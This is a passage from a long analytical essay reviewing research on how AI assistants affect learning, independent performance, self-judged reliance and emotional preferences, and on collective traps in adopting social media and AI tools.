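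AI can also encourage learning in this model. Skilled people face stronger temptation, because any short-term project they try is sure to succeed, so someone who finds self-control very hard may prefer to stay unskilled. Suppose G is 4 and α is 3.6. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 1.024 a period from working alone on long-term projects. Being skilled would give her only 1, because she would give in and do short-term projects, so she stays unskilled. With AI, she faces strong temptation even while unskilled, and the most she can get by staying unskilled is 0.896. If her discount factor is 0.95, she now does better by working alone once and becoming skilled, which gives her an average of 0.941, still less than she got without AI.

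Fudenberg and Levine don't fit their theory to data. The reversal also depends on their assumption that effort grows faster than temptation. If effort grew only in proportion to temptation, the AI would make both solo projects worse by the same amount, and her choice between them would not change.

The chess experiment fits the theory loosely, since players with the button played fewer games. But those players also pressed it, so researchers can't separate the harm of using the button from the strain of resisting it. To separate them, they would need to study people who had a button but seldom used it.

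### What people can do after the AI is gone

Unlike a chess engine, an AI assistant will answer questions on almost any subject. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope when they lose access to such an assistant, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes.

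In the first two experiments, people calculated fractions, and in the third they answered SAT-style reading questions. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar during the practice problems. It already had each problem, along with the solutions for the fractions, so people could type "answer?" and copy the result. Then the researchers removed it without warning and gave both groups three more problems to solve without help. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

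| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group | Solved unaided: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. The researchers dropped 26 percent of the comparison group and only 3 percent of the AI group, including those who failed an attention check. More of the weaker students therefore stayed in the AI group, which would have produced a gap even if AI had no effect.

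In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12 percent of each group. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which suggests that the flaw had caused much of the original gap. Each person attempted three problems, so the remaining gap amounts to roughly one extra failure for every six people. Chance would not easily explain it, and it was about the same size among people who had solved everything in the first test.

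The evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent. In the second experiment, the AI group's skip rate was only 3 percentage points higher than the comparison group's, a difference that could well be due to chance. The difference in the reading experiment was clearer.

Glessmer doubts that skipping measures persistence at all. People on a flat fee have a good reason to finish quickly, and she says she wouldn't have been motivated either if someone had encouraged her to use AI and then suddenly taken it away. Pay can't explain the gap, because both groups received the same amount. Losing the tool is a more plausible explanation. In the last two experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar before the final problems, but it had contained only worked examples or general tips, which few people would have missed as much as an assistant that did the work for them.

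### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group, and skipped 5 percent.

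People chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so these results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. It is somewhat reassuring that the three groups had done similarly well on the first test, but that test had only three easy problems and can't have shown much about how hard people were prepared to work. The 12 percent who said they hadn't used the assistant practised without AI, just as the comparison group did, yet they solved 89 percent of the problems and the comparison group solved 77 percent. Most of that 12-point difference probably reflects the kind of person who declines help, and it is as large as the gap between the comparison group and the people who asked for answers.

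These people also did well with the assistant available on the screen. That might count against Fudenberg and Levine, but only if the participants felt like using the assistant and had to resist.

Even where AI caused the lower scores, it may not have damaged anyone's ability. People who copied answers practised less, so they may just have missed the improvement that others got from working through 11 or 12 problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the effect lasted.

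### Longer experiments

Hamsa and Osbert Bastani had studied AI help in schools before the chess experiment. In their 2024 paper with colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with only their usual materials, such as the textbook. One tutor, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, used the same model with input from teachers. It guided students with hints instead of giving them the answer (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

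During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. When the researchers then took both tutors away, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the group without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor therefore prevented most of the harm, but students' higher practice scores did not make them better at mathematics on their own.

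Two other trials had similar results. André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (2025) tested undergraduates some time after they had studied with ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the harm can last. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), those with an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Fudenberg and Levine add that the assistant didn't make the engineers significantly faster, and that those who handed over the whole task learned least. This last finding, like the one about hints, is weaker evidence because the engineers chose how much to hand over.

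These experiments were short compared with a school career, but The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that followed students for longer. Six months after they first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and they were spending 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. Their entrance exam results dropped by about the same amount, though this took roughly two years to appear.

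The students in that study weren't assigned to use AI, so the researchers compared the change in their results with the change among students who hadn't started using it yet. This works only if both groups' results would have changed in the same way without AI. A student who turns to AI because he is losing interest in school, for example, would have got worse marks anyway.

### When AI helped people learn

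Contractor and Reyes got a different result, even though the students allowed to use AI in their experiment could use it as much as they liked. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI. They then tested everyone without AI, once immediately and again about a week later.

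Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. That is about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but those they wrote without help a week later were clearer and more relevant. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and more of them were in the AI group, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

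The students with AI spent no longer on the task, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more, unlike the chess players. Here too, the students chose how to use AI. ChatGPT's records show that they most often asked it to explain a concept. About half of those who used AI worked with it this way, and their gains lasted. About a third had it do the writing, and their essays were no better than anyone else's once they no longer had AI.

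Another experiment tested help that ChatGPT had written in advance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17 percent, while those without help improved by less than 2 percent. The help was more like a good textbook than an assistant, because participants could not ask ChatGPT to do the work for them.

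It isn't certain why free access to AI helped Contractor and Reyes's students but harmed the students in the mathematics study. The tasks were different. An answer to a fraction problem gives a student little reason to think about the method, whereas an explanation of gene editing contains what she needs for the test. Contractor and Reyes's students also knew that their pay depended on their performance and that they would have to answer questions alone. If that knowledge made the difference, people may use AI more sensibly when they have a clear reason to care what they will know afterwards.

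Like the undergraduates, the chess players had tests and bonuses, but they still learned less when they could press a button for the answer. The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Contractor and Reyes compared students who had AI with students who had none, while Poulidis and his colleagues compared two groups of chess players who both had AI. A student may learn more with an assistant than without one, but still much less than she would if it gave some answers only after she had tried.

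### What the design of the help changes

The mathematics and chess experiments give the best evidence on design because both randomly assigned the kind of help people got. In both, people learned less when they could get the full answer before trying to find it. Neither experiment shows exactly which safeguard matters, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and the teachers' input, and the chess app's alerts told players when to think hard, which is useful in itself.

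Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. The chess experiment didn't test either idea. In studies of phone use, people often backed out of opening an app after a short pause, which gives some support for a wait. But a player stuck in a difficult position may be more willing to wait 30 seconds than someone who picked up their phone out of habit.

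The researchers' advice on which problems to help with seems inconsistent. Poulidis recommends limiting AI assistance on problems that are challenging but feasible, and allowing it freely on others. Knowledge at Wharton says designers should consider giving help only on such challenging but feasible problems. The two recommendations are consistent if Poulidis means answers and the magazine means hints. A hint on a problem just beyond a student's ability can get her started, while an answer ends the work she would have learned from. If a problem is far too easy or too hard, she would not learn much either way.

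Such rules can also help people who struggle to organise their own study. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that refused to do their work and asked about their strategies instead. The paper concludes that AI can support students' control over their learning in these conditions, and that the rules set for the model may matter more than the model itself.

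In all of these examples, somebody other than the learner made the rules. A student who uses an ordinary assistant can set her own rules by telling it to give her only hints, but she can cancel that instruction in her next message, just as Omar can tap "Ignore Limit". None of these experiments tested restrictions that learners had set for themselves. Forty percent of the chess players would have given up all tips, which suggests that some learners want such restrictions. Judging by phones, the student would probably be more likely to stick to a hints-only setting if she had to choose it the day before and couldn't change it until the next morning.

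## Can people tell when they rely on AI too much?

People have no reason to change how they use AI unless they notice that they rely on it too much. A student who tells her assistant to give only hints, for example, has already noticed that she asks for too many answers. The chess players with the answer button also noticed, but they had one clear goal, to get better at chess. People who use an AI assistant for many purposes may find it harder to tell whether they rely on it too much. They can misjudge how much they use it, what they use it for, or how much it helps them. Using it can also change what they want, so that they come to approve of uses they once meant to avoid.

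### What people think they ask for

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared what 52 Americans believed about their AI use with their chat histories. All of them regularly brought personal questions to ChatGPT or Claude, which are built on large language models (LLMs). A tool sorted each personal request in their histories, which held about 140,000 messages going back as far as December 2022, into one of eight types. The types form four pairs, each separating requests that hand the judgement to the AI, which the researchers call using it as an oracle, from requests in which the person keeps the judgement.

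| What the person is doing | Hands over the judgement | Keeps the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Asks whether a text means a friend is upset | Asks for several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Asks whether her manager was unfair | Asks what would make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing | Asks for a plan for the evening | Asks for some options |
| Writing | Asks for a message cancelling a visit | Asks for a shorter version of her own draft |

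Before seeing the results, participants ranked eight types of AI use by how often they used each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent type, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. As a group, they tended to underestimate how often they had the AI make a decision, ranking it fourth when it was first in the records. They tended to overestimate how often they asked it to lay out the considerations, ranking it second when it was second to last.

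A screen-time report would not have corrected this mistake, because it doesn't distinguish time spent asking for options from time spent asking for a decision. Some participants may also have answered "help me work it out" because it sounds better than "tell me what to do". But 35 of the 52 expressed surprise at their results, so at least part of the error seems to be genuine misjudgment.

People can let AI make a judgement for them without relying on it too much. Someone who lets it plan her evening, for example, loses very little. The records also show only what people asked, not whether they followed the answer. When the researchers asked people how their AI use compared with what they wanted, 25 said it was about right, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and four said they used it less.

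Nineteen people resolved to leave fewer judgements to AI. Sixteen planned to change how they made decisions, for example by trusting their instincts, and only three planned to change how they put questions to the AI. Most would therefore have to remember their resolution when they next felt unsure. One participant said she tends to let AI decide for her under stress, which is when such a resolution is easiest to forget. Seven other people wanted to use AI more. The researchers collected these plans straight after showing people their results and didn't test whether anyone kept them.

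The share of personal requests in which people left a judgement to AI also rose over the period. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people miss the change because it happens gradually. AI models also improved greatly during those years, so some of the increase may have been sensible. The participants were unusual, since only 139 of the 932 people who began the survey used AI regularly enough for personal matters to qualify, and 52 finished. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who mainly use AI for other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

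### What people think AI does for their work

People can know exactly how often they use AI and still misjudge whether it helps. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they worked on. For each task, the researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI.

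Programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. But they believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, according to Dubach (2026), who writes about technology on his own site.

Suppose a task would take a programmer 60 minutes without AI. At the average slowdown in METR's trial, it would take her about 71 minutes with AI. If she thought AI had cut her time by a fifth, she would be assuming that the task would have taken about 89 minutes without it. Her mistake would be in that assumption, because she could time the 71 minutes but could not observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. To check her estimate, she would have to choose at random which of her tasks to do without AI, as METR did.

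This makes it harder for people to correct a wrong estimate of how much a technology helps them than a wrong estimate of how much they use it. Omar can look up how long he spent on his video app, but a programmer can't look up what she would have got done in an afternoon without her AI assistant.

The 19 percent applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew well. Coding tools have improved a lot since, and METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now than it did then. In its follow-up experiment, returning participants took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new ones 4 percent less, both with wide margins of error. METR calls this only very weak evidence for the size of the change. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

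Another problem was that some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, attributes this to heavy reliance on it. They may instead have simply found AI useful, as an accountant might turn down a job that ruled out spreadsheets. Either way, people who always work with AI miss the comparison that could show them whether they are wrong about how much it helps.

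METR has also surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate is for roughly the same period as the trial, which measured a slowdown, although the survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed. METR warns against accepting such answers uncritically, partly because of its own trial. AI may well be speeding up these workers now, but their impressions are weak evidence of how much.

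### Accepting an answer without checking it

People can also misjudge a single answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding their own intuition and reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test.

In the best-known puzzle from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. A quick check shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The test therefore measures whether people check an answer that feels right, and an AI assistant is another source of such answers.

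*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper on software teams, highlights the finding that surrender made people more confident even when the AI was wrong. People use their confidence to decide what to check. If an AI raises it equally for right and wrong answers, they lose the doubt that would have made them recheck their answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Admitting this often leads people to look something up or ask an expert. They are less likely to do either when they already have a plausible answer.

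The paper on software teams distinguishes surrender from deliberately giving a tool a defined job, such as checking spelling. It also allows for intentional surrender. Someone who accepts a restaurant recommendation without checking it has made a reasonable decision about her time. Researchers who study wrong answers need an AI that gives many of them, but in ordinary use, checking everything would often not be worth the effort. People rely on AI too much when they don't check an answer they would have wanted to check, and false confidence makes this more likely.

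### Coming to prefer AI

Using AI may change what people want, even when they judge their use accurately. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested this in two experiments, analyzing data from 944 people. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice.

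Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a person.

Most of the gap came from the conversations with people, which moved preferences towards people, rather than from the five-minute chats with an AI. About 68 percent of those who talked to the AI had already chosen it before the chat. Among those who talked to a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62 to 46 percent. The comparison is rough, because the experiments had no group that answered the question twice without talking to anyone.

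The same team and OpenAI ran a longer trial of everyday use, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could choose both.

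| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using ChatGPT every day shifted people's preferences towards talking to AI only when they could talk about themselves. At the end, most participants would still choose a human. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed fewer than half of them, mainly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked the personal conversations were more likely to drop out, the shift towards AI would look larger than it was. The researchers also asked only whom participants would talk to and didn't track whom they actually turned to.

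Fang and colleagues had published the trial's other results in 2025. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use. But the researchers assigned only the topics, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes. Loneliness may have led some people to talk for longer, so this finding can't show that long use caused the harm.

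### Learning or losing control?

Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister and talks to an AI about it because nobody else is awake. The AI is kinder than she expected, and after the next quarrel she turns to it first. This alone doesn't show that she has lost control, any more than going back to a new bakery she liked would.

Much of the evidence fits this innocent account. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who had wanted a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and people who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgemental than expected, so both groups had learned something. In the month-long trial, people who stuck to non-personal topics learned nothing about AI as a confidant, and their preference barely changed.

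AI also has advantages for Ruth. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that people valued AI's constant availability and the freedom to talk without burdening anyone. People in these discussions also worried about becoming dependent on it.

In a few conversations, though, Ruth can learn how it feels to talk to the AI, but not whether she and her sister will make up sooner, or whether her friends will stop confiding in her once she stops confiding in them. In the month-long trial, people whose AI more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer AI at the end. If the validation and affection caused that preference, people may be learning that the AI is pleasant, which doesn't show that its advice is good.

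Ruth used to prefer calling a friend, but she now approves of turning to the AI, so by the reflective test she has no self-control problem. But her conversations with the AI helped produce that approval, so the test doesn't settle whether she relies on it too much.

Two further checks would help, but Shi and colleagues did neither. The first is to see what people do after a few weeks without the product. Their knowledge about it should last, whereas habit should fade, as it did in the phone experiment when the payments ended. The second is to tell people what researchers know about the long-term effects and see whether they change their minds.

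*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up people from a 2024 experiment in which one group used AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. That group felt more attached to AI after five weeks. A year later, it did not clearly differ from the comparison group in its reasons for using AI or in problematic use. The attachment may have faded, or the comparison group may have caught up as it used AI more. The follow-up included only 114 people, so it could also have missed a modest difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that a few weeks of emotional use leads to lasting changes in how people use AI.

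### People who notice and carry on

Some people know they rely on AI too much and still don't correct it. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities. Several described the same cycle of using AI for an assignment, feeling ashamed, resolving to stop, and going back to it at the next deadline. "You slowly build up a version of your life that can't exist without it," one said. Several compared their use to addiction, although the interviewers never used the word.

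Shame mostly led students to hide their AI use rather than reduce it. They dimmed their screens, or closed tabs when a professor walked past. One student, who was embarrassed about using AI, still asked it for help because she felt uncomfortable going to her professor's office hours.

Guilt is also a poor measure of overuse. Some students felt like cheats in courses that allowed AI, and one felt bad even when he asked only for an example problem. People can overestimate their reliance on AI as well as overlook it, just as the Instagram users wrongly thought they were addicted.

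Deadlines make it hard to tell which of these cases are self-control problems. A student with three assignments due on Friday may use AI for one of them and later defend that choice, regretting only the workload. Another student plans to do the work himself, uses AI anyway, and regrets it, which is a self-control problem. The interviews include both kinds of account, but 19 volunteers can't show how common either is.

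Milton and colleagues asked a larger group, 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI at least weekly, whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots. Seventy-four said they did. They described using AI constantly and for everything to save effort, and letting it handle their learning, decisions and feelings. Some thought their skills were fading. One programmer said his were fading as he spent less time writing code and more reviewing it.

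The same people also responded to statements from existing scales of AI dependence, and they mostly disagreed with them. At least half of those who called themselves dependent disagreed even with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots."

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which borrow from research on substance addiction, miss what dependence on AI is like. That may be right, since a scale that measures distress will not detect someone who has calmly stopped thinking for himself. But people who say they depend on their cars mean that life would be harder without one, not that they have lost control of their driving. The disagreement about relying "too much" suggests that some of the 74 meant something similar about AI.

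Dependent users differed from the other group in how often they turned to a chatbot, but not in how long their sessions lasted. The typical dependent user turned to it several times a day, and the typical user in the other group did so several times a week. Some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. Someone who spends two minutes asking a chatbot a question before every decision wouldn't see a warning like that.

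### When is it a disorder?

Several researchers object to calling heavy AI use an addiction. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther made the case about earlier technologies, and Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and two colleagues made it about ChatGPT in 2025. Suh and colleagues summarise their argument. Frequent use alone does not prove addiction, because a programmer may deliberately and usefully consult an assistant a hundred times a day. These researchers want clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning before anyone calls such use a disorder. The WHO sets a similar standard for gaming disorder.

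Suh and colleagues studied problematic use, which they define as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. In 2025, their 114 participants rated ten statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average was 1.62. Seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree".

People who had given stronger reasons of any kind for using AI a year earlier tended to score higher on problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for most of this link, and how often people used it accounted for much less, even among people whose main reasons had been practical. But the researchers measured problematic use only once, in the same survey as emotional use, so they can't tell which came first. People who dropped out had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition, so the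 study may have lost some of those most at risk.

The ten statements also leave out two from the original scale, one about anxiety when ChatGPT is unavailable and one about trying and failing to cut down. Suh and colleagues dropped them because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. The statement about cutting down is probably the original scale's most direct measure of impaired control, so the main score is weakest at measuring impaired control, which critics consider essential.

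None of these studies meets the critics' standard in full, though they fall short in different ways.

| Study | Impaired control | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 23 of 52 used AI more than they wanted | Not measured |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Students described failed attempts to stop | Students' own belief that they were learning less |
| Milton and colleagues | 74 of 290 felt dependent, but mostly disagreed with the scales | Reported loss of skill and confidence |
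| Suh and colleagues | Few high scores; question on failed attempts left out | Few people reported interference with daily life |

The students come closest to showing trouble controlling their use, but nobody tested whether their learning had suffered. The chess experiment did measure harm, but the harm was slower progress at chess, which is much less serious than impairment in daily life.

A better study could use Cheng and colleagues' tool, which records what people ask for month by month, and also survey its users every few months about whether they had tried to cut down. Researchers could then check the records to see whether those attempts had worked.

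## When is one person's restraint not enough?

A student can know exactly how much she uses an app, wish it had never been invented, have the willpower to delete it, and still be right to keep it. If her friends arrange everything on the app, she may lose more by leaving than by staying. In a *collective trap* like this, people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it.

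Imagine a class of 21 students and an app that none of them likes. It takes up their time, so each user is $2 a week worse off than if the app didn't exist. A student without the app misses 25 cents' worth of plans and jokes each week for every classmate who has it.

| Classmates using the app (out of 20) | Her week if she uses it | Her week if she doesn't | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | $0 | Stays off |
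| 4 | −$2 | −$1 | Stays off |
| 8 | −$2 | −$2 | Either |
| 12 | −$2 | −$3 | Joins |
| 20 | −$2 | −$5 | Joins |

If nobody has the app, nobody wants it. But if the firm pays nine students to try it, everyone else has a reason to join. Eventually all 21 have it, each is $2 a week worse off, and anyone who leaves alone loses another $3.

None of these students has a self-control problem, because each planned to use the app and would choose the same again given what the others are doing. Present bias doesn't explain their choice either. Both losses fall in the same week, so discounting the future shrinks them equally, and the $5 loss is larger than the $2 loss whether she decides now or a month ahead. A lock like Omar's would make her worse off.

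Locking the whole class out of the app would leave every student $2 a week better off. Not everyone has to agree at the start. If 14 students quit together, each has seven classmates still on the app and loses $1.75, slightly less than before. The other seven then do better by quitting too. But if only ten quit, each loses $2.75, and they will probably go back.

### What students would pay to be rid of an app

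In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a trap among American college students. The experiment included more than 1,000 students, according to their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

The economists first asked how much money students would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw an offer at random and give it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept. Next, they asked students the same question, but told them to assume that all the other participants at their university would also be asked to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to leave together. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023),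 the economists promised to have all participants leave together if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same average with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
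| Users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All participants who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app alone but would have paid $24 for everyone, including herself, to leave. These answers are consistent because only in the first case would she be without an app that others still used. About 90 percent of users wanted payment to leave alone. If 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, at least half must have given both answers. For Instagram, the same calculation gives at least 36 percent.

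The two questions give different answers about which platform is the bigger trap. TikTok is the bigger trap when measured by what users would pay to be without it, but more of Instagram's users than TikTok's said they would prefer a world without their platform. The payment question covers one campus for four weeks, while the other covers the whole world permanently, so a student might welcome a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear. That difference can't explain the Instagram answers, because more users wished the platform away than would pay for a month without it. Perhaps some people are more willing to say they want a platform gone than to pay for it.

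Only 5 percent of the students would have preferred a world without map apps, so they weren't objecting to phone apps in general. But this kind of trap is probably strongest on a campus, where students share the same friends, parties and gossip. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that students don't represent all users and that older adults may have less fear of missing out. We can therefore learn little about Omar from the dollar figures.

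The economists also asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of the TikTok users, while others mentioned entertainment or addiction. People can misjudge both their own motives and how much they would miss. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram while most of their friends stayed, the people who left felt slightly better on average. Some students might therefore manage to quit by trying a month without the app and finding that they missed less than they feared, though they could feel slightly better and still get fewer invitations.

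Some of the economists have a financial interest in the subject because they founded Nomo, a company that works with other businesses to get groups of people to spend time away from social media together. This is a reason for other teams to repeat the experiment, though the economists registered their plans in advance and used real money.

Firms can also deepen a trap on purpose. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand for its product by making it worse not to have it. For example, TikTok doesn't let people without an account read comments, and X doesn't let them read full threads. This influence advantage works through a person's friends, so she can't remove it by switching off her own notifications.

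### Parents who would buy AI and ban it

Pressure to keep up may also lead people to use AI. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (PNAS, 2026), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues studied about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The working-paper version, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), gives the details. Parents named the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child in each of four cases, where 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI.

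For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of teenagers using AI, parents would pay another $1.83. If the share rose from 20 to 80 percent, the amount they would pay would rise by about $11, or more than 60 percent.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students did worse in mathematics after losing access to AI. The other parents heard only that AI helps with writing and language while students are using it. Before the warning, parents expected AI to improve quantitative skills on average, and afterwards they expected it to harm them. They would still pay almost exactly as much for it, but they were more likely to support a ban. Of the parents who had read the warning, 57 percent said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44 percent of the others.

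Bursztyn and colleagues interpret this as a rat race, in which parents buy AI so that their child won't fall behind but would prefer that no child had it. They also checked whether parents took other families' use as a sign that AI was good. If so, hearing that more teenagers used it should have lowered parents' support for a ban and raised their opinion of the product, but it did neither.

The pressure explains only part of the demand, though. Since the $11 rise was an increase of just over 60 percent, parents would have paid nearly $18 when only one teenager in five used AI, roughly three-fifths of what they would pay at the top of the range. They may simply have thought AI was useful. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI, only about 20 percent mentioned falling behind, though that was the most common type of answer. A parent may also believe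 that AI harms students in general but that her own daughter will use it sensibly. She would then buy the subscription and support the ban without feeling any pressure.

The method also has weaknesses. Every parent saw all four cases, so some may have felt they ought to give four different amounts. Only half of the people who started passed a check that they understood the payment rules, and the researchers excluded the rest. The warning reduced demand somewhat more in a second experiment, which left out the reminder of AI's short-term benefits.

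The kind of race the parents are in also matters, because it affects whether an agreement to stop would need policing. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the product whatever the others do. Every family would then gain by breaking the agreement, so it would need policing. In the class of 21, by contrast, an agreement among everyone would hold without policing, because nobody wants the app once the others have left. Some parents seem to fit each description. Most of those in a small follow-up survey said they wouldn't let their child use AI if other children didn't, but parents in the main experiment would still pay for it when few others used it.

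### Why chess audiences don't protect other work

Competition hasn't driven people out of chess, because audiences still want to watch them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has taken this as a sign that people will remain uninterested in things with no humans in them. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024), a blog post, replies that chess is entertainment, so organisers supply whatever spectators will pay to watch.

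The post contrasts this with data labelling, the work of tagging examples that AI systems learn from. Suppose human supervision adds 10 percent to the cost, and one producer drops it without losing quality. Even if most buyers boycott that producer, the few who still buy from it will have lower costs, so they can charge less for their own products and drive out the buyers who paid for supervision.

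That pressure depends on how much of the final price the work makes up. If labelling is 5 percent of a buyer's costs, supervision adds about 0.5 percent to the total, which many firms could absorb. The pressure is much stronger if labelling makes up most of the buyer's costs. The argument also assumes that buyers can check quality for free. When they can't, as with medical advice, they may have good reason to pay for a person who is accountable for the result.

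Chess is also less protected than Scott suggests. Audiences insist that a person choose the moves at the board, but professionals still have to prepare with engines because their opponents do. Most workers have no audience that insists on a human doing the work. If a translator drafts everything herself to keep her skill, many customers will still see only the price and the finished text, and more self-control won't change that.

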